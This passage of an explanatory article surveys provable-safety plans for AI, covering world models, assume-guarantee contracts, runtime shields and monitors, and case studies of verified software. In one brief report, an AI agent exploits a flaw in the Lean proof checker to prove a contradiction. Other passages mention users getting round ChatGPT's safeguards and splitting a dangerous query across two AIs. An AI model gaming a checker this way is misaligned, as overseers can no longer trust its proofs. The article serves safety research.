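# Partial guarantees in provable-safety plans for AI: verified components, runtime shields and stated assumptions

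## What do provable-safety plans for AI promise, and which parts could come first?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research plans for obtaining mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will and will not do. The plans extend formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or circuit meets a precise specification, to cover a program's effects on its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. It is a position paper that sets out a research programme, and its seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It describes the tools available in May 2024, some of which have improved a great deal since.

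Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, that record supports an estimate of its failure rate only while driving conditions stay the same, and human drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. For AI systems that could do great damage, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to state the level of risk and justify it with an argument that outsiders can check, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already must.

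The plan has three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set rather than a single distribution lets the model represent ignorance as well as chance. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result falls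 in a permitted range. Because the real world is not part of that expression, the result is only about the policy and the model.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies computability theory to safety proofs. Engineers can prove that a particular program is safe even though, as with the halting problem, no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. The usual way is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a safety violation. A finite proof then covers every run, however long. Some safe programs have no such proof, so Kang and Kim advise engineers to design a system around its proof from the start.

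### What the world model has to cover

The definition has three criteria. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should supply a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate them by allowing for more outcomes than can really occur, so that any errors make it more cautious.

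Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model need not be complete. How much it must contain depends on the specification and on where the system will work, and their worked examples differ enormously. One is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires that the new program do the same as the old one and contain none of a listed set of security flaws, so the model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, which an engineer can write down. Another is an AI that proposes climate interventions and verifiably stabilises the climate without damaging the ecosystem, but no existing climate model would support a proof of that.

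A different specification can also make safety harder to prove for the same machine. The authors count a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier goals. For that goal, the model can be little more than a list of forbidden sequences. They also describe an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound, which requires a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said that a similar proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

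A general-purpose assistant is one of the hardest systems to prove safe. If the specification is that the assistant must not contribute to serious harm, almost any consequence of any answer is relevant, including what the reader later does with it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose instead listing things each person might do, without claiming which are likely, and having the verifier check the specification against every one. This can work for a car, because a pedestrian can only move so fast. But a list wide enough to cover a chatbot's real readers includes someone who would misuse almost any useful answer, so the proof fails. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone, so better physics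 would not fill the gap.

One option is to leave such matters out of the specification. The theorem about AI agents in *Containment Verification* (2026) covers only actions that pass through a verified interface. It excludes truthfulness and manipulation by design, because judging them would require interpreting what the AI's words mean.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. The second is that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument looks weak, because a planner needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no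 auditor can read. The third reply is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but Hatfield-Dodds argues that someone must still show that the model matches reality, so the framework has only moved the problem, and the effort might be better spent on asking directly what could go wrong and why.

### Six levels of world model

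Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | What describes the world | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; the assumptions are buried in the training data and the code | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read | Its predictions |
| 2 | A trained system that generates cause-and-effect models with probabilities | Whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written |
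| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, perhaps drafted with AI help | The whole model, which human experts audit in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of basic physical laws | The proof that links model to physics |
| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in every possible world | The safety proof alone |

At level 4, a simplification is sound if it allows for everything that the underlying physics allows. Level 5 makes sense as the top level because some specifications involve the world very little. For example, a program can meet a requirement never to return a number above 100 whatever happens outside it. The authors think engineers can reach level 4 or 5 with handwritten models, like those used for aircraft controllers. They are much less hopeful about handwritten models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and would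 instead use models that AI learns or writes.

One system may mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors at level 5 and its dealings with society at a much weaker level. Engineers can then prove partial results about the sensors without waiting for a science of society. But any claim that depends on both the sensors and the people is only as good as the model of the people.

Since 2024 the verifier has advanced much faster than the world model. The authors wrote that strong guarantees, even for simple properties of software, took a lot of specialised labour, and they hoped AI would take it over. Much of that has happened. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems writing code together with a proof of its correctness succeeded 82% of the time in the Dafny programming language, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Kang and Kim recount that in October 2026 OpenAI released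 more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many with Lean proofs that a computer can check line by line.

Recent work on world models is more cautious. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show a world model to be safe, because errors also enter through memory, planning, execution and feedback. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a model can predict plausible observations and still be too imprecise for safe decisions. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, but good models to prove things about remain scarce, so the most likely early results are those that need only a small model.

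### Conditional guarantees and the trusted base

Every result in this field is a conditional guarantee of the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, compare the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Suppose an insurer promises to pay for a burglary if the householder locked the doors and did not leave the house empty for more than thirty days. If the house is burgled after standing empty for six weeks, the insurer can refuse to pay without breaking the promise. Similarly, a theorem remains true when one of its assumptions fails in practice, but it no longer gives any assurance about the system in use.

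The householder also relies on things that aren't written in the policy. The insurer has to be solvent, "burglary" in the contract has to mean what the householder thinks it means, and whoever read the fine print has to have read it correctly. For a proof, the equivalent is the trusted base, meaning everything the proof relies on but doesn't prove. This includes the specification, the model, the hardware and the proof checker (the program that confirms each step follows). Computer scientists have often used the term more narrowly, for code. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, the trusted base is the statement of what counts as safe plus a small C program that checks proofs.

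Kang and Kim identify four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not itself establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying logic must be free of contradiction, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the model must match the deployed system.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a specific list of assumptions for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware). The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as described, and that any device able to write directly to memory is absent or well behaved. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein of the seL4 project as saying that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". Anyone who wants to attack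 the system or vouch for it can therefore focus on the assumptions. This is a substantial benefit, but well short of what a layperson would take "proved" to mean.

The seL4 developers ranked the proof checker among their smallest concerns, a judgment that needs reconsidering now that AI writes the proofs. Kang and Kim report that AI testing found three flaws, since repaired, in the core of Lean's checker, and that an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two ways. Once a checker accepts a contradiction, any statement can be proved in it. Human mathematicians seldom find such a flaw by accident, but an AI that searches for any proof the checker will accept may well find it. The remedies are to check each proof again with an independent program, to prove the checker itself correct in another system, or to keep the checker small enough for people to inspect.

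Sometimes a safety guarantee depends mostly on a single assumption. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers an AI that makes predictions for a guardrail to use. Its simplest result is that, with enough computation, the deployed system becomes as safe as an ideal guardrail working from perfect Bayesian predictions, and therefore safe enough. This assumes that the predictor becomes accurate and that the ideal guardrail would be safe enough. The second assumption is a large part of the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because it reduces a question about a trained network to a question about an ideal one, but most of the safety case lies in showing that the ideal guardrail is safe enough.

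If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* quotes Einstein's remark that mathematical laws are certain only so far as they do not refer to reality, and concludes that a proof of a superintelligence's good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle. The developers of the seL4 kernel quote the same remark but conclude that people must validate a proof's assumptions by other means. Both conclusions can be right, because the list of assumptions is short for a kernel but not for a superintelligence at large in the world.

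### The case for partial results

Because nobody knows when AI will cross each threshold of dangerous capability, Dalrymple and colleagues call for an "anytime" portfolio. It would range from cheap evaluations to ambitious proofs, so that the best feasible protection is ready whenever it is needed. The term comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still give the best answer found so far. Dalrymple and colleagues call quick partial successes "both plausible and useful", with verified sensors and geofencing among the candidates, and expect them to bring benefits even if the most ambitious proposals turn out to be infeasible.

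In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, co-author Steve Omohundro argues instead that the modest results are foundations, because nobody can build the more advanced safeguards without provably secure hardware running provably correct software. A commenter with experience of provable security in cryptography was unpersuaded, arguing that researchers in that field took decades to define much simpler notions and that proving a voting scheme runs correctly does nothing about AI-designed bioweapons.

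If the full plan fails, work done as a foundation for it loses much of its value, whereas a verified sensor is still useful. But the portfolio argument shows only that partial results are worth having, and does not establish that they are the best use of the same people and money. Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, supports the research as part of a diverse portfolio. He denies that any of its approaches guarantees safety, because safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it.

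Three kinds of partial result could be achieved sooner. All are conditional guarantees, but each leaves something different unproved. A self-driving car could have all three.

A verified component comes with a component guarantee, which is a conditional guarantee about one part of the system. The car's brake controller might have a proof that it applies the requested force, provided that requests arrive in the right format and the hydraulics respond within a stated time. Engineers call the assumptions and guarantee together a contract. The model only has to describe what the controller interacts with directly, and the proof does not cover whether the car will request braking at the right moment.

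A shield is a runtime mechanism between the driving AI and the controls that blocks or replaces any action that, according to the shield's model, could lead to a violation. The AI itself remains unproved. To stop the car from following too closely, the shield needs a model of speeds and braking distances, but not an explanation of why the neural network issued a command to accelerate. The shield can act only on commands that pass through it, a limit that Kang and Kim also point out for software sandboxes.

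A guarantee under stated assumptions can cover the whole car's behaviour, but only within an operating domain, the conditions under which those assumptions are meant to hold. These might be a dry road, working sensors and other drivers who brake no harder than a stated limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give a driving example of this kind, in which the car meets a full specification in listed scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. Monitors detect when the car leaves the listed scenarios, and a backup system takes over.

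## How can one part of a system be proved safe when the rest is not?

Formally, a contract such as the one for the car's brake controller is a pair $(A, G)$ of an assumption $A$ and a guarantee $G$. A run of the system satisfies the contract if $A \Rightarrow G$, meaning that the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. The brake controller can therefore do anything without breaking its contract if requests reach it in the wrong format.

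Assume-guarantee reasoning combines contracts into a proof about the whole system. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) credits the computer scientist Amir Pnueli with formulating it in 1985. It helps with large systems, which have too many states to check one by one. Ten components with 100 states each, for example, have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combined states. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) calls this "state explosion" the main obstacle to checking large systems. Contracts also help with systems that contain AI, because they let engineers reason about a system even when nobody can model one of its parts.

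### The basic rule

Suppose that component 1 guarantees $G$ whenever $A$ holds, and that component 2 ensures $A$. Then the two together ensure $G$. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the rule in this form:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, G\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, G\rangle}$$

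Each triple lists an assumption, a component, and a property that holds in any system that contains the component and meets the assumption. An assumption of "true" means the component needs no assumption, and $M_1 \parallel M_2$ means the two components running together.

In the car, $M_1$ could be the brake controller and $M_2$ the hydraulics. The assumption $A$ is that the hydraulics respond within 50 milliseconds, and $G$ is that the car applies the requested braking force in time. An engineer first checks the controller alone, allowing the hydraulics to behave in any way that fits $A$. A separate check then shows that the hydraulics satisfy $A$. Nobody has to examine the two together, and if the manufacturer changes its hydraulics supplier, only the hydraulics need a new check.

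*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) includes a proof that, for communicating programs, the rule is sound (it never leads to a false conclusion) and complete (whenever the whole system is safe, some assumption exists that would prove it). The completeness proof uses the whole of component 2 as the assumption, and an assumption that detailed saves no work. The method saves work only when a much simpler assumption is enough, and someone has to find that assumption. According to the review *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), people traditionally wrote assumptions by hand, which limited the method's practical use.

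### When components rely on each other

In the basic rule, component 2 assumes nothing about component 1. Real components often depend on each other, and then the obvious argument can fail.

Suppose two self-driving trucks travel as a pair. Each has a controller that matches the other's speed, and each comes with the contract "if the other truck never exceeds 80 km/h, this truck never exceeds 80 km/h". Both contracts are correct, but together they don't guarantee that either truck will keep to the limit. Both trucks could drive at 100 km/h for the whole trip, and both contracts would still hold because each one's assumption would be false.

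The usual repair is to argue one moment at a time. The new contract is "if both trucks have kept to 80 km/h up to now, this truck will keep to it at the next moment". If both trucks start below the limit and meet this contract, then by induction they never exceed it. The argument also needs a delay. A truck can meet the contract by matching the speed the other had a moment ago, but not by matching its current speed, because the other truck might speed up at that very moment.

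Researchers have used this repair in different settings. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), on computer networks, makes time an explicit variable in every assumption and cites Misra and Chandy's 1981 use of induction over time. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses induction for two controllers that depend on each other, and requires a first step from which both can still keep their guarantees.

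Capucci and Myers build the delay into their definition of a component. Their basic component is a Moore machine, which has a state $s$, an output $v(s)$ that depends only on the state, and a rule $u(s, i)$ that gives the next state when input $i$ arrives. Let $\varphi$ pick out the safe states, $\alpha$ the inputs that the component assumes, and $\gamma$ the outputs that it guarantees. The engineer has to prove two things:

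$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

A component in a safe state produces an acceptable output, and an acceptable input takes it to another safe state. To connect several components, the engineer shows that their guarantees, together with the shared assumptions about the outside world, imply each component's own assumptions. This argument still holds when the components form a loop, because a component's output at any moment depends on its state and not on the input arriving at that moment.

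Induction of this kind can prove that something bad never happens, but not that something good eventually happens. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, each with the contract "if the other robot eventually moves aside, this one eventually moves aside". Both can stand still forever without breaking either contract, and nothing goes wrong at any particular moment. Capucci and Myers treat only properties of the "stay in a safe state" kind and leave more general ones to future work. Engineers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. If a car must stop within five seconds, any failure occurs at a definite moment, so induction applies.

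### Adding up the chances of failure

So far every assumption has been either true or false. In practice an engineer may know only that an assumption probably holds. If assumption $i$ fails with probability at most $d_i$, and the proof shows that the system can fail only when some assumption does, then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{at least one assumption fails}) \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n.$$

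The last step is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Adding the probabilities counts twice any case in which two assumptions fail together, so the sum can be higher than the probability that at least one assumption fails, but never lower. The bound therefore holds even if the failures are not independent.

If a system has 20 components, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking its contract, the chance that the whole system fails is at most $20 \times 0.0001 = 0.002$, or 0.2%. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least one component fails would be $1 - 0.9999^{20}$, or about 0.1998%, so assuming independence would hardly lower the bound.

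Dalrymple and colleagues consider two redundant parts that each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$. The rate at which both fail is at most $1/n^2$, but only if the failures are independent. They suggest this could apply to a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar, or to several AI models that all look for malicious inputs. But heavy snow can affect several sensors at once, and models trained on similar data may miss the same attack.

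| How the failures are related | Chance that at least one of 20 needed parts fails | Chance that both of two redundant parts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | At most 0.2% | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Independent | About 0.1998% | 1 in 100 million |
| Always together | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent could make a safety case wrong by a factor of 10,000 with just two parts. Adding the rates avoids this error.

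When failure rates are added, the allowance for each component shrinks as the number of components grows. To keep the total at 0.2% with 1,000 components, each may fail only 2 times in a million. The figures must also cover the same period, since a failure rate per hour adds up over the hours. And each $d_i$ must describe the conditions that the component will meet inside the full system. For example, a camera's failure rate on sunny roads is not useful for a car that drives at night.

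*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this bookkeeping. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, the tool concludes that the combined contract holds with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, which is the union bound written in terms of success. Engineers can support each contract with a computer-checked proof, simulated tests or a stated assumption. Because tests are only a sample, each tested bound also has a confidence level. The tool multiplies these levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The assumption makes little difference, since two bounds at 99.9% confidence give almost exactly 99.8% whether one multiplies the confidence levels or adds the chances of error.

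Their main example is an emergency brake that must keep a car a minimum distance from the one ahead. It has three distance sensors and uses the median of their readings. The maker of the radar guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the maker of the laser sensor guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning system, has no guarantee. When both makers' conditions hold, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The proof therefore covers a system that contains an unverified AI without assuming anything about the AI.

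Those conditions covered 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues could run all their tests on the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, they had shown that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as a single unit. In a similar study of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the lower bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. They wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes.

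The gains are modest. A bound of 94.59% still allows the car to get too close in about one case out of 18, and the result assumes that the sensor makers' claims are true. It also covers only the simulated car, and the researchers leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The more lasting benefit may be that after changing one component, engineers need to test or prove only that component again.

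### Learned components without a specification

The median protects the car from one bad sensor. But in many systems a neural network is the only source of some information, so the proof needs a contract for the network. Such a contract is hard to write. For example, a specification for a system that recognises pedestrians would have to define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) recommend specifying the behaviour of the entire system, or of a part large enough to specify precisely, instead of writing a separate specification for the neural network. For example, "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise and does not mention the network. Researchers call this compositional verification without compositional specification, because they still analyse the system in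 parts but do not start with a specification for each part. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia applied the idea to a model of an emergency brake in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. They combined a program that searched for runs in which the whole system broke its specification with another that analysed the neural network. Such a search can show that a network's mistakes cause crashes, but finding no crash does not prove that the system is safe.

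Păsăreanu and colleagues go further and calculate what the network would have to do. They split the system into the conventional part, which they can model, and the perception part, which consists of the camera and the network. They first check that the conventional part is safe when perception is perfect, which exposes any faults in the controller. Then they allow perception to produce any output, and use a program to find every sequence of outputs after which the system could fail. The weakest assumption on perception rules out only these sequences, so a perception system keeps the whole system safe if and only if it meets that assumption.

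Their case study is TaxiNet, an experimental network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the line and how far it has turned from the line's direction. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest version, the researchers divided both position and heading into left, centre and right. The controller and the plane's motion together had 99 states, and the program found a weakest assumption with 7 states in less than a tenth of a second. With 101 positions instead of three, the controller and motion had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

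The assumption allows many mistakes. If the plane is centred and pointing straight, the network can wrongly report that it is to the left and pointing right without harm, because the controller steers straight ahead in both cases. If the plane is to the right and pointing further right, the three of the nine possible reports that make the controller turn left are acceptable. An engineer can test a network against this kind of requirement, which is easier to meet than perfect accuracy and more closely related to safety. Boeing, which provided the safety requirements, has used the results to help work out requirements for the network.

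The basic rule still requires a proof that the network meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible because nobody can model every image that the camera might take. They instead use an assumption monitor, which stops the system as soon as the network's outputs violate the assumption. The monitored system is provably safe in the model, but it may stop often. Using error rates from 11,108 images, the researchers calculated that the chance of the monitor stopping the plane approaches 100% over long runs, though it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network. Stopping is acceptable on a taxiway, but a plane in the air would need a backup controller.

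The monitor also relies heavily on the model of the plane. It receives only the network's reports, never the plane's true position. This works because the modelled plane starts at a known point and each command has exactly one effect, so the commands alone determine where the plane is. The assumption's seven states are the combinations of position and heading that the modelled plane can safely reach. If a real plane slips on ice, the monitor continues from an incorrect position.

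For some systems the method finds no usable assumption. If the perception system passes on too little information, there may be no sequence of reports that keeps the system safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues also leave open how to divide one assumption between several learned components, such as a camera network and a lidar network. Each could be allowed more errors if the other were allowed fewer, so there may be no single best division. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* splits the verification of one network into smaller problems that need less memory, but the network must already have a specification.

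Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, object that contracts give no measure of safety once a component breaks them. They measured how often TaxiNet makes each kind of mistake and calculated the chance that the plane strays too far. The network put the heading in the right category for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For a plane that probably starts out well aligned, the worst-case chance of failure over 40 steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 30.7%, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. These figures are estimates from a set of images, not proofs about the network, but they show that a single failure rate for a learned component can be almost meaningless unless the engineer also states the conditions.

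### Composing proofs of stability

Many safety properties of machines are about stability, such as a drone returning to level flight after a gust. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which measures how far the system is from its resting state, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If $V$ keeps falling whenever it is above zero, the system settles down, and the proof doesn't require calculating its exact path.

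A component in a larger system also gets pushed around by its neighbours. The proof then has to show that it stays close to rest when the pushes are small, and returns to rest when they stop. In the version that Capucci and Myers use, the condition is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le \alpha(a) - V + \lambda(V),$$

where $a$ is the disturbance from outside and $\alpha(a)$ limits how much it can raise $V$. The term $-V$ pulls the system back to rest. The term $\lambda(V)$, called the slack, is the part of that pull that connections between components may use up. This is a contract in which the assumption and the guarantee are quantities rather than statements that are true or false.

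Capucci and Myers prove that such contracts compose and that their slacks add up. The combined proof works only if $V - \lambda(V)$ still increases without limit as $V$ grows, so that some pull towards rest always remains. As with probabilities, each added component therefore uses up part of a limited total. If each connection uses a slack of $0.3V$, three connections use $0.9V$ and leave a pull of $0.1V$, so the system is provably stable. A fourth brings the total to $1.2V$, and the proof fails. The system might still be stable, but proving it would require a better $V$ or a direct analysis of the whole system.

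The result fills part of a gap that *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* identified in 2016. The paper expressed the hope that guarantees about components could combine into guarantees about whole AI systems, but noted that the field lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing designs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, supported the work by Capucci and Myers and wants much more of it. Ammann's May 2026 plan for the agency's programme, *Safeguarded AI*, includes a library of composability results among the goals. The stability result is pure theory, and no practical tools use it yet.

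### Properties that do not divide into parts

All of these methods start with a property of the whole system that someone has already expressed in terms of what the components do. This has been done for "the car keeps its distance" but not for "no one is harmed", and there may be no set of component properties that adds up to the second.

A car can be unsafe even when its lane-keeping, distance-keeping and braking all meet their contracts. If the traffic ahead stops, the car may stop at the correct distance and in the middle of its lane, but on a railway crossing. No component has failed, because none of the contracts covers trains. Engineers can add a rule against stopping on crossings, but only after someone has thought of that danger. The requirement "no one is harmed" covers every such case, including those nobody has listed.

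The completeness theorem, by which a suitable assumption exists whenever the whole system is safe, applies only if the property is formal and the components include everything that affects it. For harm, the components would have to include the rest of the world, including pedestrians and train drivers, and nobody can prove that these people meet a contract. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification against harm needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for each, but neither is easy to formalise in general. The researchers think harm can sometimes be defined for one particular setting, which amounts to replacing "no one is harmed" with a narrower property.

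Even a fully formal property can hold for every part and fail for the whole. Suppose one program publishes a random string of bits, and another publishes a secret message with its bits flipped wherever that string has a 1. Either output alone is random and reveals nothing about the message, but anyone who has both can recover it. Similarly, a person could split a dangerous question between two AI systems so that each answer is harmless by itself but the two together are dangerous. A proof that each system gives only harmless answers would not rule this out.

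Adding a component can also destroy a guarantee that held before. A proof about a car's brakes may assume that only the brake controller can command them. That assumption fails if someone installs an entertainment system that can send commands to the brakes over the same wires. Every contract for software on a shared computer also implicitly assumes that other programs cannot tamper with the component's memory or devices. An operating-system kernel such as seL4 can enforce this, so a proof that the kernel keeps programs apart supports every other contract on the machine.

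## How well have formally verified components held up in use?

Most formally verified components so far are ordinary software, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. Hackers and testers have attacked several of them, and the results are the best available evidence of how well component guarantees hold up in practice. The world models involved are small, describing only a processor, its memory and the data that may arrive.

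When a system with verified components fails, the fault may be in behaviour that the proof covers, in the trusted base, or at the boundary. The trusted base includes the specification, the model of the processor and the proof checker. Boundary faults are in unverified code that passes data to the verified part or acts on its results. Proofs often assume that this code works, so its faults could also count as trusted-base faults, but here they count as boundary faults.

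If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the verified code has no faults within the proof's scope. Testers who attack that code are therefore checking whether the trusted base is sound.

### Hackers against a verified helicopter

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could make vehicles hard to hack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results from inside the agency. A "Red Team" of professional hackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team took over a small quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

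Engineers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it has no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, which attackers often exploit to run their own code. They also proved that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that any proper message that arrives will eventually reach the motor controller. The last property does not guarantee that messages arrive, because an attacker can jam the radio. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct. The Red Team had another six weeks and the full source code, but could not break in.

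Some of the improvement in this comparison must come from the redesign rather than from verification, and the test cannot show how much. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and the engineers replaced most of its software, partly with code in a new language that rules out memory errors.

The second phase is better evidence. The engineers put the seL4 kernel on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. They configured seL4 to keep two partitions apart, one with the verified, security-critical code and the other with Linux and an unverified camera application. The Red Team then received full administrator access to the Linux partition, as if they had already hacked it. In six weeks they could neither break out of it nor disrupt the vehicles. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from inside in flight, which destroyed the camera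 application but didn't affect any function needed to fly.

seL4's proof covers the separation between partitions, and the attackers started right next to that boundary. However, the result rests on six weeks of work by one team, with physical and hardware attacks ruled out. Verification was also labor-intensive. According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and writing the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C took two person-years, while the proof took another eleven and ran to about 480,000 lines. The developers spent nine more person-years on their tools.

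### Bugs in a verified compiler and in verified networks

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can put bugs into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces do what the source code specifies. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly.

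Researchers who tested several compilers reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues trace the CompCert bugs to two places. One was the unverified front end, which reads the source code and prepares it for the later stages. The other was CompCert's model of the hardware. For example, the model omitted the 16-bit limit on a field in one PowerPC instruction, so the compiler could produce an impossible instruction without violating its theorem. The compiler testers spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations in CompCert's verified middle stages and found none, though they found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested.

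This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for verified components, because it has a control group. The testers, who had no stake in CompCert, ran the same test on the same stages of verified and unverified compilers. CompCert's developers have since repaired and verified the front end too, so verification now covers more of the compiler.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues did a similar study of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep shared data consistent even when some of them fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs found through testing and code review. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None of the 16 was in the verified protocol code. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in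 the verification tools.

A wrong answer matters just as much to users when it comes from the connecting layer. But the concentration of faults there helps testers decide where to look. The researchers built a toolkit to test the interfaces between verified and unverified parts, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A compression program that AI agents wrote and proved

By 2026 AI agents were writing both programs and proofs. Ten of them, working without human help, built a file-compression program called lean-zip in the Lean language. One of its main theorems is that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original:

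$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ smaller than 1 gigabyte.}$$

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes using Anthropic's Claude to attack lean-zip, a program with correctness proofs in Lean. kirancodes first removed the proofs and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code "had no bugs". Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on past flaws in similar programs. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two faults outside the code that the proofs cover.

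One was in the Lean runtime, a body of C++ code that every Lean program uses while it runs. When a program asks for an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping. The computer keeps only the last 64 bits of the sum, so a request for the largest possible array wraps around to a tiny one:

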